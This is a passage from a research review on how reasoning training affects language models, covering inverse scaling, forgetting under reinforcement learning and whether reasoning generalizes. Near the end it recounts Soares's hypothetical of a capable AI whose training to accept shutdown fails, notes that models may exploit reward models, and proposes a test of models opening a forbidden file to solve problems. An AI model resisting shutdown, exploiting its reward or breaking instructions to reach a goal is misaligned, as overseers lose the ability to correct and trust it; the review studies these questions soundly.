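A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an incoherence of 0, and the value rises as its answers vary more between attempts. On GPQA, errors became more scattered as thinking got longer. This fits better with a model that is unsure of the answer than with one that longer thinking steadily leads towards a single tempting mistake, since that model's errors should become more alike. GPQA has no planted distractors, though, so the counting task might produce a different pattern.

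The best evidence that longer thinking causes errors is the Claude models' performance on that task. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 did worse with longer thinking in all three set-ups and with both kinds of distractor. In the controlled set-up, every question received every budget, so confusion over particular questions can't explain the result there. The instruction itself may have done some of the harm, since a demand to use thousands of tokens implies that the question is hard. When the cautioned prompt removed that demand, Opus 4's losses on the version with code became smaller but didn't disappear.

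Forcing a model to keep reasoning can also cause errors by making its output break down. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls as the output becomes unstable and repetitive. Hu and colleagues describe the same rise and fall in their survey. This failure is different from reasoning fluently to a wrong conclusion.

Claude's losses on the counting questions are therefore probably an effect of longer thinking. The decline on the logic puzzles is more likely to have appeared because attempts that had already gone wrong ran longer, since none of the models clearly got worse on them when prompted to think more. R1's 40-point drop, the most dramatic in the study, also appeared only in the natural set-up.

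### More compute on frontier models

The models Gema and colleagues tested all came out in the first half of 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier studies for using older reasoning models and ignoring differences between them. It finds that some models can sustain long traces and benefit from them on hard tasks, while others do best with short traces whatever the difficulty. The paper attributes this to differences in post-training. Such differences may also explain the contrast between Claude and OpenAI's models on the counting task.

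*Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) gives this idea some experimental support in models that take audio as input. Accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning in an untrained model and varied erratically after standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%. These results suggest that inverse scaling can depend on what the training rewarded, but they may not carry over to traces of many thousands of tokens, because the best version used only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

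On difficult benchmarks, more computation usually helps current models or at least does no visible harm. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4. Each model had far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow and could submit up to 999 answers per task. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget.

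| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested token budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
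| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are less surprising, because the usual budgets for those benchmarks were already large.

These results don't contradict inverse scaling, because the scoring McFadyen and colleagues used can't show a decline. They counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, and on HealthBench they took the highest score. A model that submits a right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still gets full credit.

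Part of the gain also came from feedback. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone using a model to answer a question they can't check couldn't provide this feedback.

McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission, which is closer to how people use a model. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it, much as Caldarella and colleagues' models did within a single trace. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

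McFadyen and colleagues' models also spread their extra tokens over separate calls instead of one ever-longer trace. The researchers capped the thinking in each call at 16,000 tokens because others had reported that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaks there, and the models could try a substantially different approach after each submission. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* distinguishes extending a single line of reasoning from sampling several complete answers or searching among partial ones. A model that starts a single line from a misconception has to correct itself along the way, whereas a fresh attempt can avoid the mistake altogether.

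## Whether the weaker skills are lost or only unused

When a reasoning model does worse on some task, training may have removed the skill from its weights. The skill may also still be in the weights, but habits from training keep the model from using it.

A lost skill should return only with retraining, whereas an unused one should return when someone changes the prompt, switches the thinking mode or edits the thinking trace.

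If a new prompt brings a skill back, the skill had survived, but a prompt that fails doesn't show that the skill is lost, because another prompt might work. Repeated failure isn't proof of loss either. After constraint training, Wei and colleagues' model failed many maths problems in every attempt, yet it solved some of those problems when forced to begin with a worked step. Successful retraining tells us little, because it could restore a skill that was lost or one that was only unused.

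### Losses hidden inside a gain

A rising score can also hide forgetting. Suppose a model solves 600 of 1,000 problems before training and 700 after. It may have kept all 600 and gained 100, but it may also have lost 60 and gained 160, or even lost 300 and gained 400. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call this exchange correct-set turnover. They count a problem as mastered when all of the model's sampled answers to it are right, usually eight of them, and calculate

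retention = problems mastered at both times / problems mastered at the earlier time

If the 600 problems were all mastered at the start and the model lost 60 of them, retention would be 540/600, or 90%.

Turnover happens because GRPO learns nothing from a mastered problem, whose answers all earn the same reward. Training on other problems still changes the weights, and this can cause the model to answer the mastered problem wrongly. GRPO can then learn from the problem again and correct the mistake, but only if the problem comes up again, which it won't if training goes through the data only once. Facts and formatting rules have even less protection, since maths training seldom includes them.

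Qin and colleagues measured turnover mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that takes images and text, during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, eventually to about 190 of the roughly 500 it had ever solved.

That count overstates the forgetting. A model that solves a problem half the time will probably solve it in at least one of the first few tests, and will then appear to have forgotten it in half of the later ones. Another of the paper's figures has the same problem. Of 1,275 reviews of previously mastered problems, 269 (21%) included a wrong answer, but a model with a steady 97% chance of answering each problem correctly would make at least one error in about 22% of sets of eight answers.

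Their controlled experiment is more convincing. Each run started from the same saved copy of the model and returned a group of mastered problems to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the run with immediate review.

Qin and colleagues turned this into a method called ReMind, which keeps a queue of mastered problems. Every fifth step, queued problems replace a tenth of the batch, and the model writes new answers to them. A problem leaves the queue if all its new answers are right, and otherwise goes back in. These reviews made up only about 2% of the training prompts. With them, the number of once-solved problems that the model got wrong fell from about 190 to 155. Average accuracy on eight image-and-text benchmarks was 64.1%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary GRPO.

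Most of that gain didn't depend on tracking mastery. Reviewing randomly chosen earlier problems raised the average to 62.9%, about 70% of the way to ReMind's score. A second full pass through the data left validation accuracy at 49.7%, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

### Easy problems after hard ones

The problems a model loses the ability to solve may differ systematically from those it learns to solve. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied this by training copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easier or harder parts of MATH, a set of competition problems. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned early, which would make reinforcement learning improve a model mostly on problems it can already solve.

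The table gives the percentage of problems that each copy solved at least once in 128 attempts, after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems preserved this measure best. But when Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run to 2,048 steps, both the share of problems solved in 128 attempts and the average accuracy on MATH-500 fell. Over the same period, the model solved a growing number of the problems that the starting model had never solved. Some of that rise is luck, since a second set of 128 attempts would solve a few of those problems even without training, but luck doesn't explain why the number kept rising with further training.

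This is better evidence of loss than a fall in ordinary accuracy, because a skill that had only become less likely to appear should still show up at least once in 128 attempts. But the result comes from one small model trained on a deliberately narrow set of problems, and developers normally mix problems of different difficulty.

### Skills outside the training problems

Turnover occurs among problems like those the model trained on. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for losses on other kinds of task, again in models that take images. Released reasoning versions of Qwen2.5-VL generally did worse than their starting models on tests of perception and robustness. MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored close to its starting model, perhaps because its developers included other kinds of task in the reinforcement learning.

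Phan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves, either on reasoning problems alone or with general data mixed back in, which is called replay. The table shows results for four of their nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | Reasoning only | Equal replay | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (marking out objects in images) | 65.1 | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) | 39.5 | 38.6 | 38.1 | 39.7 |
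| VizWiz (blind people's questions about images) | 50.8 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.6 | 33.9 | 31.9 | 34.2 |

After reasoning-only training, the model scored 7.6 points lower on LISA and about one point lower on OCRBench v2, but higher on the other seven benchmarks. Its gain of nearly 12 points on VizWiz is evidence against Phan and colleagues' broader claim that reasoning training erodes perception.

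Replay restored the LISA score, but partly through direct practice. The replayed data included RefCOCO, a set of exercises in locating objects from descriptions, which is similar to LISA's task. The data also included text-reading exercises, but the model did slightly worse on OCRBench v2 after equal replay than after reasoning-only training.

RECAP, the paper's own method, adjusts the weight of each objective during training. It adds an objective's recent rate of improvement to a measure of how much its loss fluctuates, and gives more weight to objectives with a higher total. Based on the paper's figures for late in training, the reward for correct answers would have only about 6% more weight than the reward for formatting. This small difference seems unlikely to explain all of RECAP's advantage over equal replay, so differences between individual runs may have contributed.

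Phan and colleagues didn't test whether a different prompt would have restored the lost points on LISA, so it's unclear whether the model lost the skill or only stopped using it.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a new skill with very little forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised training or GRPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, which let them compare models that had made the same progress on the new task.

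Shenfeld and colleagues tested earlier skills on six benchmarks, including IFEval and TruthfulQA. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed almost as well on these benchmarks as before while improving at the new task. Supervised training caused substantial losses, especially when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with a sharp drop in earlier skills. The paper plots a single score for all the earlier skills, so a gain elsewhere could hide a loss on IFEval.

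Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes a model's answers less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible answer:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum over answers of: new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

One of their experiments used a small network that sorted images of digits into even and odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network answers an image of a 4 with "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and odd digits the rest. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers in proportion to how often the network gives them, so it tends towards 80% "4" and 20% "8". Supervised training with the label "8" tends towards 100% "8". Both trained networks are then always right, but the KL divergence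 from the original network is 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised training.

In the digit experiment, the version of KL divergence described above, measured on the new task, explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, and the version with old and new swapped explained 96%. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71%. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34% to 58% in the digit experiment, which fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the size of the weight change doesn't predict lost knowledge.

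To test the explanation directly, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels that would change the digit network's answers least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from staying close to the model's existing answers. In the chemistry experiment, training a model only on its own correct answers preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO did, so penalizing wrong answers wasn't essential.

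Nguyen and colleagues found a similar contrast in released models. They estimated each trained model's outputs by straight-line extrapolation from its starting weights. The estimates were close for models trained with reinforcement learning and very poor for models trained with supervised learning, although the models also differed in their training data. As they extended the run on only hard problems, the extrapolation began to fail and the model stopped solving some easy problems it had solved before. Small weight changes may therefore preserve a model's existing skills only until further training makes the changes larger.

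DeepMath-Zero doesn't fit this explanation well, because it did much worse on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone. Its answers may have changed a lot even though its weights hardly changed, but Yao and colleagues measured only the weights.

### From maths to other tasks

Huan and colleagues found the same contrast between methods in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, trained only on maths. They tested the two copies on science, code, planning and language tasks as well as IFEval.

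| Benchmark | Before | Distilled on thinking traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (detecting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

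Reinforcement learning on maths improved all six scores, while distillation lowered four. The Transferability Index for the first four tasks, +79.6 for reinforcement learning, depends heavily on ACPBench, where the base model scored so low that the relative gain was enormous. (The paper also gives the average of those four scores as 60.0, but they average 51.0.)

Some of the distilled model's weaker skills seem to be unused rather than lost. Its HaluEval score of 2.3%, like the lowest scores in Li and Ng's study, probably has more to do with answers the scoring program couldn't parse than with missing knowledge.

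Huan and colleagues also compared the words the models chose with those the base model would have preferred. In one example, a user asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The distilled model's response contained 158 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The 158 included many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", a habit from maths that the email didn't need.

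In their survey, Hu and colleagues describe studies in which reinforcement learning partly reversed losses from earlier supervised training, unless that training had overfitted the model too badly. This suggests that some of the skills that seemed lost after supervised training had survived it.

Reinforcement learning on several tasks in succession also causes little forgetting on average. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on five sequences of text or visual puzzles. Training on later tasks lowered scores on earlier ones by only 2.47 points. For a sequence of ten text tasks, they estimated the direction in which each task would push the weights. In 82% of task pairs, the directions partly agreed, so an update for one task should also help the other slightly.

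Replaying old puzzles and having the model write new answers to them raised the final average on that sequence from 49.9% to 63.3%, while replaying them with their old answers lowered it to 47.5%. Across all five sequences, the benefit of new answers came from learning new tasks better, and forgetting got slightly worse. Luo and colleagues tested only reasoning puzzles, so their results are little help in predicting what happens to facts, abstention or formatting, which may share much less with the rewarded tasks.

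### Sorting the losses

The losses in factual recall, abstention, constraint following and easy tasks probably have different causes. Even for a single skill, the evidence can suggest that it is lost in some models and only unused in others.

| Loss | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that thinking overturns | Probably unused | The same weights can give the right answer with thinking off |
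| Facts missing after distillation into small models | Probably lost, at least in part | Supervised training on another model's traces can change a model greatly, and thinking first usually helps recall |
| Facts missing after reinforcement learning alone | Undecided | Results differ between models, and loops account for some failures |
| Abstention | Probably unused | A system prompt increases it, and traces often express doubts that the final answers omit |
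| Constraints in Qwen3-32B | Probably unused | Repeating the constraints before the answer raised hard accuracy by 15 points |
| Constraints in small or distilled models | Undecided | Repetition helped one small model much less, but intrusive reasoning habits may explain some failures |
| Right answers abandoned during overthinking | Probably unused | The model gives the right answer if forced to stop earlier |
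| Easy maths problems after long training on hard ones | Probably lost | The share solved in 128 attempts falls |

The judgements on abstention and constraints are less certain than they may look. The experiments show that the trained models have some unused ability, but the models may have had just as much before training. Kirichenko and colleagues' system prompt also increased abstention in ordinary models, and Fu and colleagues didn't try repeating the constraints with Qwen3-32B's starting model. A proper test would give the same changed prompt to a model from before and after training and check whether the gap in performance closes.

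Testing whether a model has lost facts requires a different method. Yao and colleagues' probes might have shown whether the models still contained the missing knowledge, but the published accuracies appear to be wrong. Researchers could instead ask each question many times, with thinking off and on, before and after training. If a model often gave the right answer before training and never gives it afterwards in either mode, it has probably forgotten the fact.

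## What uneven transfer implies for the claim of a general reasoning engine

Uneven transfer seems to be evidence against a general reasoning engine, because an engine that serves any task shouldn't make a model worse at spotting an unanswerable question or counting two pieces of fruit. How strong this evidence is depends on which tasks reasoning can help with, and on whether the failures come from the engine itself or from how the model uses it.

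The idea of a general reasoning engine comes from an older debate about how AI systems will behave in situations unlike their training. In that debate, "capabilities" are what a system can do, and "alignment" is how well what it tries to do matches what people want. A property generalizes if it still holds in new situations.

### Positions from before reasoning models

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects capabilities to generalize further than alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argues that many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same arithmetic applies to any set of objects. A system that learns enough of them falls into what he calls an "attractor well" and becomes competent in fields it never trained on. The system's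 goal can still vary, and nothing similar pulls that goal towards the one its designers intended.

He illustrates this with an invented company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. Then one system becomes far more capable. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because wishful thinking would spoil almost any plan, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving almost any goal.

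A reader commenting on the post asks why a system wouldn't learn to solve scientific problems well before it learned to pursue goals coherently. This matters for reasoning models because rewarding correct answers to maths problems trains problem-solving much more directly than it trains coherent pursuit of goals.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory describes learned values as a collection of separate influences, called shards. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, shards form when something rewarding happens, and particular contexts activate them. For example, when a person tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, making them more likely in similar company. The podcast AXRP (2023), which interviewed Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on what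 AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

Of these older positions, shard theory is the closest to the heuristics reading, but it concerns values rather than skills. Someone could value different things in different contexts and still use one general ability to plan for all of them. One can therefore accept both shard theory about a model's goals and the general-engine reading about its reasoning.

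In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's claim, mainly because he thinks judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume it is bad, but it has no such simple remedy when it is unsure how to reach an outcome. Millidge expects language models to learn human values with almost no extra training, since people write so much about those values.

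He also points out that reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, are often a small layer on top of a much larger model. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the small layer takes the large model's internal activity as input and so relies on what that model has learned. Millidge acknowledges that his argument doesn't settle which values to instil or how. He adds that a system trained directly against a reward model might learn to exploit it.

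Soares and Millidge partly address different questions. Soares is concerned with what a system will want, while most of Millidge's reasons concern what it can recognise. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* also makes this distinction, arguing that neural networks' bias towards simple solutions does more to preserve smart behaviour in new situations than to preserve aligned behaviour, and that the main obstacle isn't AI systems misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

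Soares, Pope and Turner, and Millidge set out these positions before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. None of them predicted how training on maths would affect hallucination or formatting.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, notes that training reasoning models depends on perfect outside checks, which exist for maths and code but not for philosophy or running a business. Developers hoped that the reasoning would carry over to problems without such checks. The review says that it did carry over to new problems in science and maths. It also repeats a report, which its author treats as hearsay, that the models got slightly worse at things like poetry.

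### The argument from uneven transfer

The case against a general engine has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A general reasoning engine should improve a model's performance wherever reasoning can help.
2. On several tasks where reasoning can help, reasoning reinforcement learning brings no improvement or does harm.
3. Reasoning reinforcement learning therefore doesn't build a general reasoning engine.

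The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but both need qualifying.

Recalling facts is a poor test of the second premise, because reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never stored. When the model has stored the fact, reasoning helps more often than it hurts.

Better tests are whether a model notices that a maths problem lacks a necessary number, ignores irrelevant details in a counting question, and keeps commas out of an answer. It can do all of these by checking its work, a skill that reasoning training is supposed to teach.

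Despite the number of papers, the evidence that reinforcement learning harms these tasks is narrow. Many of the largest losses in abstention and instruction following occurred in distilled models. Reinforcement learning alone raised IFEval scores in some models and lowered them in others. The counting failures were found in finished models that were not tested before their reasoning training. The clearest loss from reinforcement learning itself is in abstention, where Shi and colleagues' four models all refused fewer unanswerable questions after training on maths.

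Some of the losses also shrink after a change of prompt, which makes them weak evidence about how general a model's reasoning is.

The main problem with the first premise is that a general engine can be badly directed. Suppose two models each detect the missing number in 90 of 100 faulty maths problems. Model A reports every fault it detects, so it passes 90 times. Model B learned in training that only a numerical answer earns a reward, so it reports the fault 15 times and makes up an answer the other 75. The two models detect the fault equally well, but B has a habit of answering anyway. DeepSeek-R1 looked more like B in Fan and colleagues' test. It questioned whether the problem was solvable in about 95% of its traces, but passed only 16.5% of the time.

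A habit of never stopping could do similar damage, by leading a model to abandon a right answer.

But if this defence counts every failure as bad direction, no result could count against a general engine. A defender should therefore say in advance what would bring the missing ability back and what it would then look like. For abstention, the right prompt should make a model better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not just more likely to refuse. The evidence is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that their system prompt raised abstention without causing many more unnecessary refusals, but Thakur and colleagues found that models other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain mostly just declined more questions.

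People also disagree about what belongs to the engine. Deciding when to stop or admit failure is arguably part of reasoning, and a model that reasons well about algebra but badly about its own progress has a gap in its general ability. The argument from uneven transfer is fairly persuasive to someone who counts these decisions as part of the engine, but much weaker to someone who considers them separate habits.

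### General machinery with narrow control

A third position is that a model has reasoning machinery that works on many kinds of task, but narrower habits from training determine when and for how long it uses that machinery.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) supports this position by trying to reconstruct a reasoning model from its base model. The base model generates the text, while "category vectors", directions in its own internal activity, steer it towards particular kinds of reasoning step. The reasoning model supplies heuristics for using these vectors. If the combination performs as well as the reasoning model, training may have mostly taught the base model when to take steps it could already take.

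The reconstruction recovered about 76% of performance for models trained with reinforcement learning. The result for distilled models differed sharply, and the paper concludes that the two kinds of training teach fundamentally different things. This fits Huan and colleagues' experiment, in which distillation and reinforcement learning on the same maths questions had very different effects on other tasks.

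The method shows that these components can reproduce much of a reasoning model's performance, but the model itself might work differently. It also can't establish that the base model's reasoning steps are general, because a step that helps in maths could be useless elsewhere.

Hu and colleagues' survey describes other studies that support this view. Given enough attempts, a base model can solve as many problems as its trained version, and researchers have found directions linked to backtracking in base models before any reasoning training. But another study found that trained models could produce solutions their base models never did. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggest this is because reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if earlier supervised training has taught it the basic skills. Reinforcement learning therefore probably does more than teach a model when to reason.

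If the third position is right, the model gets most of its general machinery from pretraining on text. The finished model would still have a general reasoning engine, but reasoning reinforcement learning would have contributed less to it than the general-engine reading implies.

The survey also describes several ways models control their thinking badly. The length of a trace often depends more on how closely a problem resembles the training data than on how much computation it needs. Some models keep thinking after an instruction to answer directly, or discard a correct answer they have been given and start again. As problems get harder, models first think more and then less, even when they have plenty of tokens left. However, one study found that models can detect a problem's complexity early in processing and adjust how much they reflect.

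The third position could explain almost any failure as a failure of control. For a fair test, researchers could choose the thinking mode and stopping point for each question, instead of leaving those choices to the model, and measure the losses that remain. Perfect choices would add about 8 points for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 22 for Qwen3 on GPQA, but both figures rely on knowing the right answers.

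Better control over when a model thinks wouldn't recover all the lost performance. After long training on hard maths problems, Nguyen and colleagues' model failed all 128 attempts at some easier problems, which looks more like forgetting than poor control.

### The findings compared

The table compares the three positions with the main findings. Its entries are judgements, because none of the positions makes numerical predictions.

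| Finding | General engine | Habits tied to rewarded tasks | General machinery, narrow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on maths raised scores on six other tests | Fits | Fits only if those tests resemble maths | Fits |
| After reinforcement learning on maths, four models refused fewer unanswerable questions | Needs a separate habit of answering | Fits | Fits |
| Thinking corrects more remembered facts than it spoils | Fits | Neutral | Fits |
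| Reinforcement learning alone improves instruction following in some models and harms it in others | Fits poorly | Fits | Neutral |
| Repeating the constraints helps a model follow them | Neutral | Neutral | Fits |
| Models reach a right answer and then abandon it | Needs a separate habit of continuing | Fits | Fits |
| Claude models get distracted by irrelevant details, while o3 resists them but stumbles on trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits if the models learned different habits |
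| Long training on hard maths loses some easier problems | Needs forgetting | Fits | Needs forgetting |

The heuristics reading and the third position each fit five of the eight findings without added conditions, while the general-engine reading fits two. The third position fits that many partly because it is so flexible. The rows on positive transfer and distractors are more useful for telling the positions apart.

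The heuristics reading explains positive transfer least well. Huan and colleagues' model improved on healthcare exams and common sense about time after training on maths, and it is hard to see why habits specific to maths would help with either. But the model started as a base model, so some of its gains may come from learning to give a readable answer and stop.

The distractor results are harder to reconcile with the general-engine reading. If different kinds of training all teach the same lessons about good thinking, models from different developers would be expected to fail in similar ways, but Gema and colleagues found one pattern of failure in Claude models and another in OpenAI's. The developers used different base models and data, so the contrast can't be attributed to reasoning training alone. Soares could also reply that these models hadn't fallen far enough into the attractor well.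 If so, the failures of different developers' models should become more alike as the models become more capable. Repeating the tests on current models would show whether they do.

Many of the other findings barely help to choose between the general-engine and heuristics readings, because both make them likely. Bayes' rule shows how little such a finding should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(finding | general engine) / P(finding | habits)

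A finding that maths training made a model abstain less is only weak evidence against a general reasoning engine. The reward gave nothing for abstaining, so the drop was likely whether the training builds a general engine or habits. As an example with invented numbers, take someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely, and who gives the drop a 70% chance if the training builds a general engine and 80% if it builds habits. After learning of the drop, they should lower their probability of a general engine from 50% to about 47%.

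Four independent findings of this kind would lower the probability of a general engine to 37%. But four tests of abstention after similar training probably share a cause, so together they should count for little more than one. A single finding that was 60% likely if the engine were general and 20% likely if it weren't would change the probability much more, raising it from 50% to 75%. Improvement on a task that has nothing in common with maths, not even the form of the answer, might be such a finding.

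### "Intelligence" against "obedience"

Uneven transfer can also seem to support the claim of a general reasoning engine. Fu and colleagues conclude from MathIF that models often become less controllable as they become more intelligent, and they call this dilemma central to the alignment problem in reasoning models. At face value, this resembles Soares's prediction, because a general skill improves while obedience declines.

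The paper's own results don't show a general conflict between reasoning and instruction following. Across the 23 models tested, those that solved more maths problems when given no constraints also tended to follow more constraints when these were added, with a correlation of about 0.77 calculated from the paper's figures. Qwen3-14B followed constraints best and came within about a point of the highest maths score. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL-Zoo had the lowest maths score and met every constraint on only 9% of prompts. The models differ in size and training, so the correlation doesn't mean that better reasoning makes a model follow constraints better, but the results do show that models can be relatively good at both.

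Adding constraints also lowered maths accuracy in 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-32B fell only from 72.6% to 70.0%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. These drops suggest that the models tried to meet both demands and had difficulty combining them. If they had ignored the constraints to focus on the answer, their accuracy should have changed little. But difficulty alone may not explain the pattern, because in the four models that Fu and colleagues examined by problem set, the relative drop was larger on school maths than on the harder AIME problems.

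Breaking a rule against commas is particularly weak evidence that a model has a different goal. In Soares's argument, safeguards fail because they get in the way of what the system is trying to achieve, but using commas doesn't help a model solve an arithmetic problem. More likely, the model uses commas out of habit, and maths training never rewarded the care needed to avoid them throughout a response. Compliance improved when Fu and colleagues repeated the constraints, which also suggests a lapse, although a model with other goals might follow a harmless rule after a reminder too.

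Following a constraint is equally weak evidence of good goals. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with little more than the five numbers that a constraint required, which satisfied the constraint but didn't give the user what they wanted. Soares warns against reading much into results like these. He expects models to do better on measures of alignment before the failure he is worried about, so a MathIF score, whether high or low, would be weak evidence about his prediction.

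Millidge's argument is easier to test on instruction following. If judging is easier than doing, a model should be better at detecting a broken rule than at avoiding the mistake. In Li and colleagues' tests, checking their own drafts helped most models on IFEval but made most of them worse on ComplexBench, where constraints can depend on one another. Judging may therefore be easier only when the rules are simple, and a model can detect a broken rule without being disposed to follow it.

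Refusing harmful requests is closer to what people usually mean by alignment. Hu and colleagues' survey cites studies in which distilled reasoning models refused fewer harmful requests than the models they started from, and forcing shorter traces made answers less harmful. Another study in the survey found that reasoning models have the knowledge needed to recognise unsafe requests but fail to use it during reasoning. This resembles the gap between uncertainty expressed in a trace and a confident final answer, and it could also be a problem of control.

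Showing that a model has a different goal would require a test in which breaking a rule sometimes helps solve the problem. Researchers could give a model a hard problem and tell it not to open a certain file. In one version the file would contain the answer, in the other nothing useful, and the model could tell which before opening it. If it opens the file in 10% of attempts in both versions, it is probably unreliable at following the instruction. If it opens the useful file 40% of the time and the useless one 2% of the time, it can evidently follow the instruction but puts solving the problem first. MathIF lacks this contrast because breaking its comma rule never makes the maths easier.
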